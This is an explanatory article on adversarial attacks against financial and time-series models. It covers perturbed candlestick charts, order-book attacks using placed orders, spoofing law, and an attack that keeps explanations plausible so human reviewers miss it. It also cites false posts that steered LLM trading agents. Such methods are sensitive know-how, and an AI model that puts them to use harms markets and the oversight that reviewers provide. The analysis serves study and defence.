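A fair comparison would give each budget in at least two units, such as per cent of price and share of the window's range, along with how much the price normally moves in one period.

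### Price series that could exist

Even a tiny perturbation may produce data that no market could. A valid series has to satisfy several conditions:

- The high is at least as large as the open and the close, and the low is no larger than either.
- Every price is a whole number of ticks.
- Volume is a whole number and never negative.
- A price that appears in several windows has the same value in all of them.
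- Moving averages and other indicators match the prices and volumes behind them.
- If the network receives two images of a window, both show the same prices.

The standard attacks don't account for any of this. The second bar of the engulfing example closed at its high of 50.41. If FGSM has a budget of two cents and the gradient points towards a higher close and a lower high, it produces a close of 50.43 and a high of 50.39, which is impossible because a bar can't close above its high. Raising the high to 50.43 makes the bar valid but reverses one of the attack's two changes, so the valid version will probably be less effective.

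Tick size can make an attack impossible. If prices move in one-cent ticks, a budget of 0.02 per cent allows a one-cent change to the price of a 50-dollar share. It allows no change to the price of a 5-dollar share, because 0.02 per cent of 5 dollars is only a tenth of a cent.

Pixel attacks are the least likely to produce an image that matches a real price series. A 20-day chart shows 80 prices but has thousands of pixels, and the attack changes each pixel separately, so almost no combination of changes corresponds to any set of prices. GAF images are equally constrained. In the three-day example from the first section, the diagonal fixes the rescaled prices at 0, 1 and 0.5, and these prices force the pixel for days 1 and 3 to be −0.87. If an attack lightens this pixel to −0.80 without changing the diagonal, no price series could generate the resulting image.

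Whether an altered chart must show a possible price series depends on where the change is made. Someone who alters a data feed must keep the series possible, because a one-line check would reject a bar whose high is below its close. This constraint doesn't apply to malware that alters the image after the program has drawn it.

An attack can lose much of its strength when it has to produce a valid series, in which overlapping windows agree on the value at each moment. Su and colleagues made older attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each moment. On road-traffic data, PGD and four other attacks then failed to raise the error of one forecasting model, and some lowered it. Random picking is a crude repair, however, and an attack that they designed to be consistent still harmed the forecasts. Fink and colleagues also found a consistent attack on their beam-signal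 network at CERN. A single perturbation, shared by a run of overlapping windows, changed the network's output from the correct class to a wrong one throughout that stretch and left the rest of the recording looking the same. They tried it on only one recording, as a proof of concept.

### The 2019 transfer from images

Researchers adopted the habit of ignoring such conditions from image research, along with the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied FGSM and a multi-step version of it to a public archive of 85 datasets.

 

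The datasets include food analysis, engine noise and electricity use. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network, then one of the most accurate classifiers for such data, changing each value by at most 0.1. Most series in the archive have a standard deviation of 1, so this limit is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2 per cent on average, and the many-step attack lowered it by 56.89 per cent. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the reported losses of 56.7 and 66.7 per cent on the Beef dataset match 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. The attacks didn't use the test labels. The altered series also lowered the accuracy of a second type of network, by 38.2 and 42.8 per cent, although the attacks didn't use that network's weights.

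Short series and simulated series were harder to attack. One dataset with only 24 values per series needed a budget of about 0.3, and three of the six datasets hardest to attack were simulated, so their classes follow from a formula. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that a small change isn't enough to disturb a class that people designed to be recognisable. Candlestick windows are even shorter and are also labelled by written rules, yet attacks on them often succeed. One possible reason is that changing a price by a single tick can change the class a candlestick rule assigns. If so, some attacks counted as successes changed the correct class, and the classifier was right to change its answer.

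The 2019 study didn't check whether the altered series kept their classes, but for some datasets the check was hardly necessary. In one, the task is to tell Arabica from Robusta coffee by a measured light spectrum. The correct class depends on the beans, so altering the recorded curve doesn't change it. For the same reason, a false price in a data feed doesn't change an outcome label.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) trained a network to generate perturbations and found weaknesses on all 42 datasets they tried. Their targets included a classical, non-neural method that gives each series the class of its nearest neighbour. They also pointed out that labelling a time series can take expertise, whereas almost anyone can label a photograph. This makes it harder to notice when an attack has changed the correct class.

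### What a viewer notices in a line

People spot changes in a line much more easily than in a photograph, so a small perturbation budget is a less reliable stand-in for invisibility in time series than in images. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *TSFool* by changing one value by about 38 per cent in a photograph and in a heart trace. The altered pixel is hard to find, while the altered point in the trace is obvious. Luszczynski makes the same point about financial series and notes that researchers designing earlier attacks paid little attention to whether the result was believable. The difference matters for chart networks because the network may receive a GAF image while the trader looks at a line or candlestick chart.

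FGSM is especially easy to see on a plotted line because it moves every value up or down by the full budget, which adds a square wave. Han and colleagues removed the sharp edges by averaging the perturbation over neighbouring time steps. Shown a pair of traces, two specialists picked out the altered one 95 per cent of the time with the ordinary attack and 62 per cent with the smoothed attack, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

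Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, a different team from the candlestick researchers, turned smoothness into a measure. They take the perturbation's change from each moment to the next and compute the variance of those changes:

smoothness score = variance of (δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

Here δᵢ is the perturbation at moment i, and a lower score means a smoother perturbation. Adding 4, −4, 4, −4 and 4 cents to five prices scores 64. Adding −4, −4, 0, 4 and 4 cents scores 4, although the largest change is the same. In 81 per cent of comparisons, 57 people recruited online judged the examples made with this measure to be closer to the original than those made with Euclidean distance. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original and attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise, so a change can be visible without arousing suspicion or altering the class.

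The smoothness measure misses false trends, which matters because trends are what price models are meant to detect. Adding 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cents to successive prices gets a perfect score of 0 because each step is the same size. There may still have been good reason to use smoothness in later attacks, and *Fre-CW* (2025) credits Pialla and colleagues with adding a smoothness penalty to the many-step attack.

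Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that slow shifts in level are the easiest to see, so they remove these shifts and keep only fast fluctuations, mostly in the part of the series that best distinguishes its class. This reduced the Euclidean size of the perturbation by about 17 per cent at a similar success rate, but size is a poor guide to what people notice. Both approaches remove the square wave, and which one leaves a less visible perturbation probably depends on the data. Jitter is easy to see on a smooth heartbeat trace but might be invisible in one-minute share prices, which are already jagged.

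Dynamic time warping allows for changes in timing. The prices 100, 100, 105, 100 and 100, 105, 100, 100 are about 7 apart in Euclidean distance, but their warped distance is 0 because the same peak comes one step earlier. Belkhouja and colleagues found that classes separate more cleanly under this distance. But they also prove that, for the same numerical limit, it admits every series the Euclidean limit admits and others, so it keeps the class unchanged only if the limit is tighter. Even then, it is risky for candlesticks, because moving a Morning Star back by one bar adds little or no warped distance, but the last three bars no longer form the pattern.

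Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who built the benchmark with controlled futures) compare the shape of an altered series with whole classes. Their coefficient divides the series' distance from the centre of its original class by its distance from the centre of the class the network chose, after adjusting for how spread out each class is. A value below 1 means that the series is still closer to its original class. They asked 65 volunteers which class each of seven altered heart traces fitted better. The traces came from an attack with a low average coefficient of 0.63, but for two of them most volunteers preferred the network's supposedly wrong class.

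Those volunteers weren't doctors, and seven traces is a small sample, but the candlestick research doesn't include the question they answered. Showing traders a perturbed chart on its own and asking them to name the pattern would directly test whether its class had changed. The labelling program could also label the same chart for comparison.

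## Can an attacker get the perturbation into market data?

Even a valid altered price series may never reach the model. An attacker who doesn't control a data feed has to alter the data by trading, and can change only what the exchange lets any trader change. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) tested how much harm an attacker can do within that limit.

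### A record that anyone can add to

An exchange keeps waiting orders in a list called the order book. A limit order is an offer to buy at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above one. It waits in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. The exchange publishes the number of shares waiting at each price, so a new order soon appears in the data that every trading firm receives. Here is a made-up book with two prices on each side.

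| Side | Price ($) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 9.02 | 500 |
| Sell | 9.01 | 500 |
| Buy | 9.00 | 400 |
| Buy | 8.99 | 600 |

The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked reduce each snapshot of the book to one number, the size-weighted average price:

SWA = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares

The sums cover the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. In the made-up book, the SWA is 18,009 / 2,000, or $9.0045. If someone offers to sell another 200 shares at $9.02, it rises to 19,813 / 2,200, or about $9.0059, even though nobody has traded and the best prices haven't changed. The rise is odd, because extra supply usually suggests that a price will fall. The attacker can't push the average above the highest price in the book or below the lowest.

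Each input is one minute of these averages, taken every hundredth of a second, for a total of 6,000 numbers. The model predicts whether the price, as measured by the SWA, will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The data came from the first hour of trading in Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares on Nasdaq in autumn 2019, with 16 days used for training and four for testing.

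For each share, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a multilayer network with four hidden layers and a recurrent network. The nine models were right 34 to 37 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing among three classes. The paper gives a standard error of 0.5 points, based on 10,000 test windows. But four hours of test data contain only 1,440 non-overlapping ten-second periods, so the uncertainty is probably above one point, and some of the models may be no better than guessing. The researchers present them as a test bed for attacks and don't suggest that anyone would trade on them.

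### Carrying an order forward

The attacker in this study can add whole shares at any of the twenty prices, but can't remove or change other people's orders. Each order stays in the book, so the simulation adds it to every later snapshot that includes its price, until the historical record shows a trade at that price. The simulation then treats the order as filled and removes it. The attack can compute gradients through this process, from the model's error back to the number of shares placed at each moment.

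The capital an attack requires is the total value of all its orders, and its cost is the loss in the attacker's wealth over the minute. An order to sell 200 shares at $9.02 requires $1,804 of capital whether or not it fills. It costs nothing if it never fills, but if it fills and the price then rises by a cent, the attacker is $2 worse off for having sold.

The attacks cost less than $1 each on average, because few orders fill within a minute and prices move in the attacker's favour about as often as against. Since a limit on cost would not have constrained attackers, Goldblum and colleagues limited capital to $100,000 instead.

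### Nine models under attack

The first attack takes up to 200 gradient steps away from the correct class and stops as soon as the model is wrong. The comparison attack places random orders worth more than $2 million. The last column gives the average capital of the successful chosen attacks.

| Share and model | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Random orders (%) | Chosen orders (%) | Capital ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
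| Ford, linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | 26,808 |
| Ford, multilayer | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | 24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 | 10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4 | 35.0 | 19.5 | 34,513 |
| General Electric, multilayer | 36.9 | 33.7 | 9.9 | 23,853 |
| General Electric, recurrent | 35.7 | 33.0 | 20.6 | 12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2 | 37.5 | 29.0 | 53,805 |
| Nvidia, multilayer | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 | 49,556 |
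| Nvidia, recurrent | 37.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 5,327 |

The multilayer network for Ford lost 29 points, which means the attack reversed 80 per cent of its correct answers. The attack's orders made up about 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book. If Ford's price levels were a cent apart, that many extra shares would move the average by no more than about 0.04 cents.

Random orders cost over 80 times as much and had much less effect. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise, but accuracy is a poor test of this because a model with random outputs is still right a third of the time. Random orders cut the Ford multilayer network's accuracy from 36.6 to 33.1 per cent, which erased its entire advantage over guessing. They may have changed a large share of its outputs, with new errors and lucky corrections cancelling out. Measuring the flip rate would show whether they did.

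### The price of one share

The models for Nvidia's stock were much harder to attack, and the researchers attribute this to rounding. The gradient attack calls for adding fractions of a share at thousands of points in the minute, but an exchange accepts only whole shares, so the program rounds any fraction of 0.05 or more up to the next whole share.

Ford's order book held so many shares that rounding 0.3 of a share up to one made almost no difference. Nvidia traded about a fifth as many shares as Ford, and the published averages suggest that its visible book held roughly a fiftieth as many, so one share was a much larger fraction of the book. Nvidia also cost about $180 a share at the time, against $9 for Ford, so the $100,000 limit allowed only 555 Nvidia shares, compared with about 11,000 Ford shares.

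Goldblum and colleagues suspect that price models for such shares are more robust in general. That may be true, but the attack computes a continuous perturbation and then rounds it to whole shares, which weakens it. A search restricted to whole shares might do better, so the result is weaker evidence about the models for Nvidia's shares than about this attack.

### Orders chosen in advance

No trader could carry out the attacks in the table, because computing them requires information a trader wouldn't have. The attacks push the model's prediction away from the correct class, which depends on the price over the next ten seconds. Computing even the first order requires data from the whole minute. The attacks also use the model's weights, which a trading firm keeps secret. Goldblum and colleagues make the same point, and call these attacks a tool for analysis that poses no real security threat.

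Their second attack drops all three assumptions. It is a targeted universal perturbation, written as a schedule of orders. The schedule specifies positions in the order book rather than dollar prices, so it still applies after the price moves. The researchers built one schedule on the linear model for Ford and another on the multilayer network, then tested both on all three models.

| Model attacked | Schedule built on linear model (% fooled) | Schedule built on multilayer network (% fooled) |
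|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Multilayer | 23.8 | 36.1 |
| Recurrent | 31.2 | 40.5 |

The orders made up about 1 per cent of the book. The recurrent network had resisted gradient attacks better than the multilayer one, but it was the easiest to fool with a schedule built on another model. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign that a network merely hides its gradients, and Goldblum and colleagues suspect that this is the case here.

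The percentages count only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that lay outside the target class. For the multilayer network, these were 123 of 341 inputs. For a model with 36 per cent accuracy, roughly a quarter of all inputs qualify, so a rate of 40 per cent covers about a tenth of the total. The paper doesn't report how predictions for the other inputs changed, although turning a wrong answer into the target class would be just as useful to an attacker. It also gives no rate for random orders. The percentages can't be compared with the 93 per cent that Nehemya and colleagues reached by altering a data feed, because that figure counts every input.

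The successful schedules tended to create a brief dip or peak in the average, after which the models predicted a return to normal. As with the false trends in the data feed, these predictions may have been reasonable given the false evidence.

### What a recording can't reproduce

The simulation's main weakness is that it replays the other traders' actions from 2019 unchanged, whatever orders the attacker adds to the book. Real traders watch the book and might trade against the new orders, move their own prices or withdraw. Their reactions could strengthen the false signal or erase it.

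The simulation also fills orders too easily. Exchanges usually fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so if 5,000 shares are already waiting at a price, a trade of 100 shares won't reach a new order at the back of the queue. The simulation fills the new order anyway. As a result, it removes some of the attacker's orders too early and charges the attacker for trades that wouldn't have happened.

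Other simplifications favour the attacker. The cost excludes trading fees and anything after the minute ends, when most of the orders are still open. An attacker who leaves them open may later have to buy or sell at a bad price. Cancelling them avoids that loss but brings the attack closer to spoofing. The simulation also places every order at its planned hundredth of a second. Each test minute begins with the first order of the schedule, whereas a firm that predicts every second would see the schedule at a different stage each time.

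The attacker's remaining orders are still part of the average ten seconds later, so they can also affect the quantity the model is supposed to predict. A label taken from the original order book may then be wrong for the altered one.

### Simulated markets that react

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) uses a small artificial market in which the other participants do respond. They are 40 investors who want to buy or sell and one market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the difference between the two prices. The market maker moves its prices when the order book holds unequal numbers of buy and sell orders. The attacker doesn't know this rule, so it trains a simple model to predict the next price move from the order book. It then computes an FGSM perturbation for that model and converts it into very small orders.

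| | Market maker's average profit |
|---|---|
| No extra trader | 177,000 |
| Extra trader with random orders | 71% of that |
| Extra trader with adversarial orders | 67% of that |

Most of the damage came simply from having another trader in the order book. Choosing that trader's orders adversarially took away only four more percentage points. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the ordinary investors lost less than before. The experiment shows that orders can carry a perturbation into a market that reacts to them, but it doesn't measure how fragile a trained model would be there, because the market maker follows a fixed rule and isn't a neural network.

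*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) used a more detailed simulator with many kinds of automated trader. It attacked three trading programs that had learned by trial and error, including one from an industrial partner. The attacker was a fourth program, trained to make the victim make worse decisions. Under attack, the victims' returns fell by 64 to 95 per cent. Only 10 to 18 per cent of their losses came from trades with the attacker, so most of the harm came through changes in the market.

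The attacker lost between 14 and 43 per cent of its own portfolio. Ataiefard and Hemmati consider this cheap because the victims lost higher percentages, but the victims' losses appear to be a share of their profits, while the attacker's are a share of its starting money. Suppose each starts with $100,000 and the victim would have earned $2,000. At the average loss rates for the weakest victim, the victim would lose about $1,760 of that profit and the attacker would lose about $16,700. The attack makes sense only for someone with a much larger interest in the victim's failure.

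Ataiefard and Hemmati criticise Goldblum and colleagues for assuming low-level access to the victim's inputs. The criticism is partly fair, because the earlier study edits recorded data, but those edits consist only of orders that any trader could place. Ataiefard and Hemmati's own attacker sees each of the victim's decisions, and its training reward depends on the probabilities behind them, an advantage few real traders would have. They argue that many platforms publish trading decisions, but that argument doesn't cover a firm that trades anonymously. They also didn't test random orders, which did most of the harm in Miot's market.

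A simulated market that reacts to a trader's orders can still react unrealistically. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023), a neural network trained on past data generates the other traders' orders and sets each price relative to the current best price. A trader who keeps one order at a slightly better price therefore shifts the prices of all the orders the network later generates on that side of the book. Real traders have their own views of what a share is worth and might not follow so closely.

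### Tiny orders in the gaps

A simpler reason some models are fragile is the way their input lists the order book. In *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) examined the usual format, which gives the ten best prices on each side and the number of shares at each, skipping prices with no orders. A made-up example with three prices instead of ten shows what happens when someone offers a single share at $10.03, where nobody was selling.

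| Place in the input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.02, 300 shares | $10.02, 300 shares |
| 2 | $10.04, 200 shares | $10.03, 1 share |
| 3 | $10.05, 500 shares | $10.04, 200 shares |

A single share moved one price to a different position in the input and pushed another out. Wu and colleagues kept the original labels because the best prices stayed the same.

They tested four models on order books for five shares on the Helsinki exchange, filling the gaps on both sides with orders of the smallest size. DeepLOB, a convolutional and recurrent network designed for order books, was the most accurate of the four, but its accuracy also fell the most, from 77.2 to 47.5 per cent. With the added orders, it classified almost every input as "stationary", which was the correct answer for 47 per cent of the test set. In a repeat with five training runs, its accuracy under the same orders averaged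 51.4 per cent.

The repeat comes from *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same four researchers that also proposes a remedy. Its new input format has a fixed place for every possible price near the middle of the book, including prices with no orders, so adding one share at an empty price changes one number from 0 to 1 and leaves the others in place. With the old format, a recurrent network's score fell from 70.7 to 57.8 per cent when the extra orders were added. With the new one, it scored 75.2 per cent with or without them, and a version of the format that adds up the shares from the best price outwards scored 77.5 per cent both times.

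This repair also improves ordinary accuracy, which is rare. But it doesn't show that the networks can resist an attacker, because nobody chose the orders to fool them. The attacks on Ford changed the number of shares at existing prices, and the new format passes such changes straight to the network. The gap-filling orders require little money and no knowledge of the model, but they are of limited use to a manipulator because they made DeepLOB predict no movement, and someone who wants it to buy needs it to predict a rise.

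### Millions of orders on Coinbase

Live markets offer some evidence on whether traders respond to orders that never fill. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) studied bitcoin and ether trading on the crypto exchange Coinbase. They trained a small network to predict the range of likely price moves over the next second from the recent flow of orders. For each new order, they then calculated whether its presence would improve the expected result of a $100 trade on the other side of the book, after accounting for the risk that the new order itself gets filled.

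They ran it on all 88 million orders from four days in December 2024. Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31 per cent had a positive expected gain, and the abstract concludes that these orders "could spoof the market". The share among orders of all sizes was 7 per cent. (The description of the training data gives December 2022, which may be a misprint.)

The 31 per cent is not an estimate of how much spoofing takes place. The exchange data don't identify traders, so they can't show what a trader intended by an order, and an honest trader might place the same one. The figure also counts any gain above zero, and the main saving on a $100 trade is a fee of 0.05 per cent, or five cents.

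The effect on prices was small too. In the second after a flagged large order, bitcoin moved in the favourable direction by an average of 0.0015 per cent, which is $1.50 on a bitcoin worth $100,000. After other large orders, the average move was a third of that size. Some of the difference may arise because traders place large orders when they already expect a move. The study suggests that waiting orders can influence a market, which Goldblum and colleagues couldn't show with recorded market data. It doesn't test whether such orders can make a particular trading model choose a particular class.

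### The law on spoofing

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act added a ban on spoofing to the US law on trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explains in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) that spoofing under this law means placing a buy or sell order with the intent to cancel it before it fills. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld a futures trader's conviction under the ban and observed that high-frequency trading had created opportunities for spoofing.

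The definition of spoofing depends on what the trader intends to do with the order, regardless of whether a person or an optimisation program chose it, or whether it misled a human or a neural network. Placing orders to fool a model while planning to withdraw them is therefore spoofing. The definition doesn't cover a trader who is willing to let every order fill, though other rules against manipulation may still apply.

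The Dodd-Frank ban on spoofing covers trading "on or subject to the rules of a registered entity". *The Evolution of Spoofing Enforcement*, an article for practising lawyers, explains that this means conduct on a futures exchange. Goldblum and colleagues cite Dodd-Frank as the reason spoofing is illegal, but their attacks use Nasdaq shares, and separate securities laws cover the manipulation of share prices. Fabre and Challet say that crypto exchanges lack market surveillance and strong regulation.

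### A trading robot in Oslo

There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone using crafted orders to fool a neural network that predicts prices. The closest real case involves a simpler program, a trading robot run by the broker Timber Hill. The robot quoted prices for several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange and adjusted them after every trade, however small. Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, ruled on two day traders who had separately noticed this weakness. Between November 2007 and March 2008 they used small trades to move the robot's prices, then reversed their positions at a profit. One made about 243,000 kroner before fees and the other about 156,000.

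The traders had no access to the robot's code and learned its behaviour by watching its quotes, much as a black-box attacker learns from a model's outputs. But they exploited a fixed rule, using real purchases and sales that sometimes lost them money. Their method worked partly because few other people were trading those shares. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and in March 2008 the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares.

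A lower court convicted both men, an appeals court acquitted them, and the Supreme Court let the acquittal stand. The leading opinion found that their trades fit the wording of the ban on manipulation, since they gave misleading signals and produced artificial prices. It nevertheless concluded, with some doubt, that the law wasn't meant to punish them, because they had traded openly, done little harm to the wider market and exposed a flaw that Timber Hill then corrected. One judge disagreed. The European Union has since replaced the directive behind the Norwegian law, so the ruling is a poor guide to what is legal today.

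False news is a more direct way to influence some trading programs. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and US share prices briefly fell. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) cites that episode and tests false posts on trading agents built on large language models. One post led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to trade about $16,000 of shares in the direction the attacker chose. The agent's own effect on the price caused an estimated loss of at most $5 to $20 per attack, and profiting from the agent's trades would require a second attacker with more resources.

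The lack of known attacks on neural price models is only weak evidence that none has happened. A firm whose model buys at a bad price may assume it was an ordinary wrong prediction, and a firm that discovers an attack has little reason to publish it.

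## What the findings mean for a model in use

A wrong output, whether caused by an attack or an accident, costs money only after other parts of the trading system act on it. Those later steps can stop the error or make it worse. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes how small errors can grow in such systems, because one automated step triggers the next with little human oversight and outputs can later return as inputs.

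### From a wrong class to a loss

Suppose an attack causes a trading bot's network to classify an ordinary chart of a 50-dollar share as a Bullish Engulfing pattern.

1. Prediction: the network outputs "Bullish Engulfing" with a probability of 75 per cent.
2. Trading rule: the bot buys on this pattern if the probability is at least 70 per cent. At 65 per cent, the attack would have changed the class and cost nothing.
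3. Position size: the bot normally spends $100,000 on this pattern, which buys 2,000 shares.
4. Risk limit: the firm allows at most $60,000 in one share, and the bot already holds $20,000, so the order shrinks to 800 shares.
5. Execution: the order uses up the cheapest offers, and the bot pays an average of 5 cents a share above the fair price. Selling the shares again costs another 5 cents each.

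The loss is 800 × $0.10, or $80. Without the risk limit it would have been at least $200. The price may also move while the bot holds the shares, but if the false signal contains no information, those gains and losses cancel out on average.

An attack success rate measures only the effect on the model's predictions. To estimate the financial loss, a firm needs to know, for each class, the number of attacked inputs, the success rate and the average loss per successful attack.

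expected loss = Σ n_c × s_c × L_c

In another hypothetical, a bot bets $5,000 on each Hammer and $100,000 on each Bullish Engulfing pattern. A successful attack makes it bet the wrong way, which costs 0.2 per cent of the position on average.

| | Hammer | Bullish Engulfing | Average success rate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts attacked in a year | 10 | 50 | | |
| Loss per success | $10 | $200 | | |
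| Success rate, model A | 80% | 20% | 50% | $2,080 |
| Success rate, model B | 20% | 80% | 50% | $8,020 |

The two models have the same average success rate, but model B loses almost four times as much. Weighting the rates by the number of charts gives 30 and 70 per cent. This still understates the difference because it ignores the size of the trades. A limit of $50,000 per position would roughly halve both losses without changing either network, but it would also halve the profit from correct Engulfing signals.

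The loss also depends on which class replaces the correct one. If an attack changes the label from Hammer to Inverted Hammer, the bot may place the same trade, since traders read both as bullish. The candlestick studies by Chen and colleagues left this out, so nobody can convert their success rates into dollar losses.

### Faults that nobody designed

Ordinary data errors can change a network's input far more than an attack does. One such error is a bad tick, a recorded price at which nobody traded, such as 5.00 instead of 50.00. If the genuine prices in a window run from $49.50 to $50.50, this bad tick widens the range from $1 to $45.50. On a chart 61 pixels high, the genuine prices then fit into one or two rows, and any pattern in them disappears. A GAF image has the same problem, because rescaling puts all the genuine prices between 0.98 and 1.

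A simple filter will catch a price that is 90 per cent too low. Mismatched data feeds are harder to notice because every price looks reasonable. One vendor may record the last trade of the day as the close, while another uses the price from the closing auction. A firm that trains its network on one vendor's history and trades on another's live feed may be giving the network inputs that differ slightly from its training data every day.

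An update to the chart-drawing library can change every image even when the prices are correct. A new version might smooth the edges of the candlesticks and turn some black and white pixels grey. Comparing price feeds wouldn't reveal this, but the firm can redraw a thousand old windows with both versions and count how many of the classifier's outputs change.

A model that resists faults and noise may not resist crafted changes, because random changes mostly cancel out while crafted ones add up. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind *TSFool*) compared random and crafted changes in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, using one dataset of heart traces and three synthetic ones. When every value could move by up to 10 per cent of the series' range, random changes produced the attacker's chosen class in 1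 to 12 per cent of cases, and crafted changes in 45 to 95 per cent.

A model that withstands an attack may still fail on faulty data, because a fault may be far outside the range of changes the attack was allowed to make. Even a certificate of robustness to changes of up to two cents per price doesn't cover a price that is 45 dollars too low, a missing minute or a redrawn chart.

### When several models make the same mistake

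Firms that buy a model from the same vendor, or train their own on the same data and features, may make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose ten firms each run a model that has a 5 per cent chance of a false "buy" in a given minute. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five firms buy together is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and feed, the chance that all ten buy together is 1 in 20. The average number of false purchases is the same in both cases.

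The experimental evidence for shared errors is mixed. Attacks transferred almost completely between Nehemya and colleagues' three networks, which used the same inputs, but poorly between general forecasting models. Using the same inputs may therefore matter more than using the same type of network, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

We can only guess how the market would react. Ten simultaneous orders might raise the price enough to make other bots buy, or other traders might sell into the rise and end it within seconds.

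A firm can at least look for dependence among its own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks assess risk "in aggregate" as well as model by model, including the models' reliance on common data, assumptions or methods. Dependence may be hard to find in purchased models, because vendors don't always disclose their code or data.

### Explanations that look right after an attack

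Some firms might rely on a person to catch wrong outputs before they cause a large trade. Software can help by highlighting the parts of a series that most affected the network's output, and a reviewer may trust it if the highlighted part makes sense. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked this safeguard by changing a network's prediction while controlling its explanation.

Their attack, TSEF, starts with a target class and a reference explanation, which is the stretch of the series that the software should highlight. It then works in two stages:

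1. Find a short stretch whose removal moves both the prediction and the explanation towards their targets.
2. Split that stretch into slow and fast fluctuations, and strengthen or weaken each of them until the network outputs the target class and the highlight falls in the right place.

The attack has to change only selected values. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a one-step attack on every value spreads the highlight over the rest of the series, and that the spread increases with the number of values outside the reference stretch.

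The next table shows results for TimeX++, one of the three explanation methods tested. The match score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the highlighted values agree with the reference.

| Change to the series | LowVar (synthetic): target class reached (%) | LowVar: match | Heart traces: target class reached (%) | Heart traces: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.4 | 0.79 | 9.3 | 0.64 |
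| PGD, ignoring the explanation | 84.6 | 0.26 | 94.6 | 0.64 |
| TSEF | 84.8 | 0.85 | 95.1 | 0.71 |

On LowVar, PGD badly disrupted the explanation, which could have warned a reviewer. TSEF was just as successful at changing the prediction, but the explanations for the series it attacked matched the reference better than those for series with harmless random noise. A reviewer who trusts sensible-looking explanations would therefore trust the attacked series more than the noisy ones.

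The results on the heart traces are arguably more worrying. PGD is not designed to preserve the explanation, yet it left the explanation about as good as random noise did. The same is true of the other two synthetic datasets, where the match scores under PGD and random noise differ by only about 0.03 with all three explanation methods. So a reviewer may get no warning from the explanation, even under an ordinary attack.

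None of the datasets is financial, and the attacker knows the weights of both the network and the explanation software, which is a lot to assume about someone tampering with a price feed. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that the output is right. A reviewer can check a pattern label by getting the prices from a second source and applying the rule directly. An outcome label has no such rule, so comparing the input with another feed may be the only useful check. A bot that trades every minute leaves no time for either check, except perhaps on unusually large orders.

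### Official rules in late 2026

The most relevant EU rules cover algorithmic trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 (2017)*, or RTS 6, requires investment firms to test each year whether their systems and controls can withstand "increased order flows or market stresses". This wording doesn't require them to test crafted inputs. Firms must also have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU, and it appears in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook.

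In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of control that firms should have. "Hard blocks" automatically stop orders that break a limit, and "soft blocks" alert a trader. Firms should consider the risks of signals from neural networks when setting these controls.

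A hard block can also cap how often a strategy repeats a trade, which would limit the damage from a fixed perturbation that keeps triggering the same purchase. ESMA treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour as a reason for new tests. Retraining a network would probably qualify, and so might switching to a new chart-drawing library.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers adversarial examples in Article 15 (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities, with measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no minimum score but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness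 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

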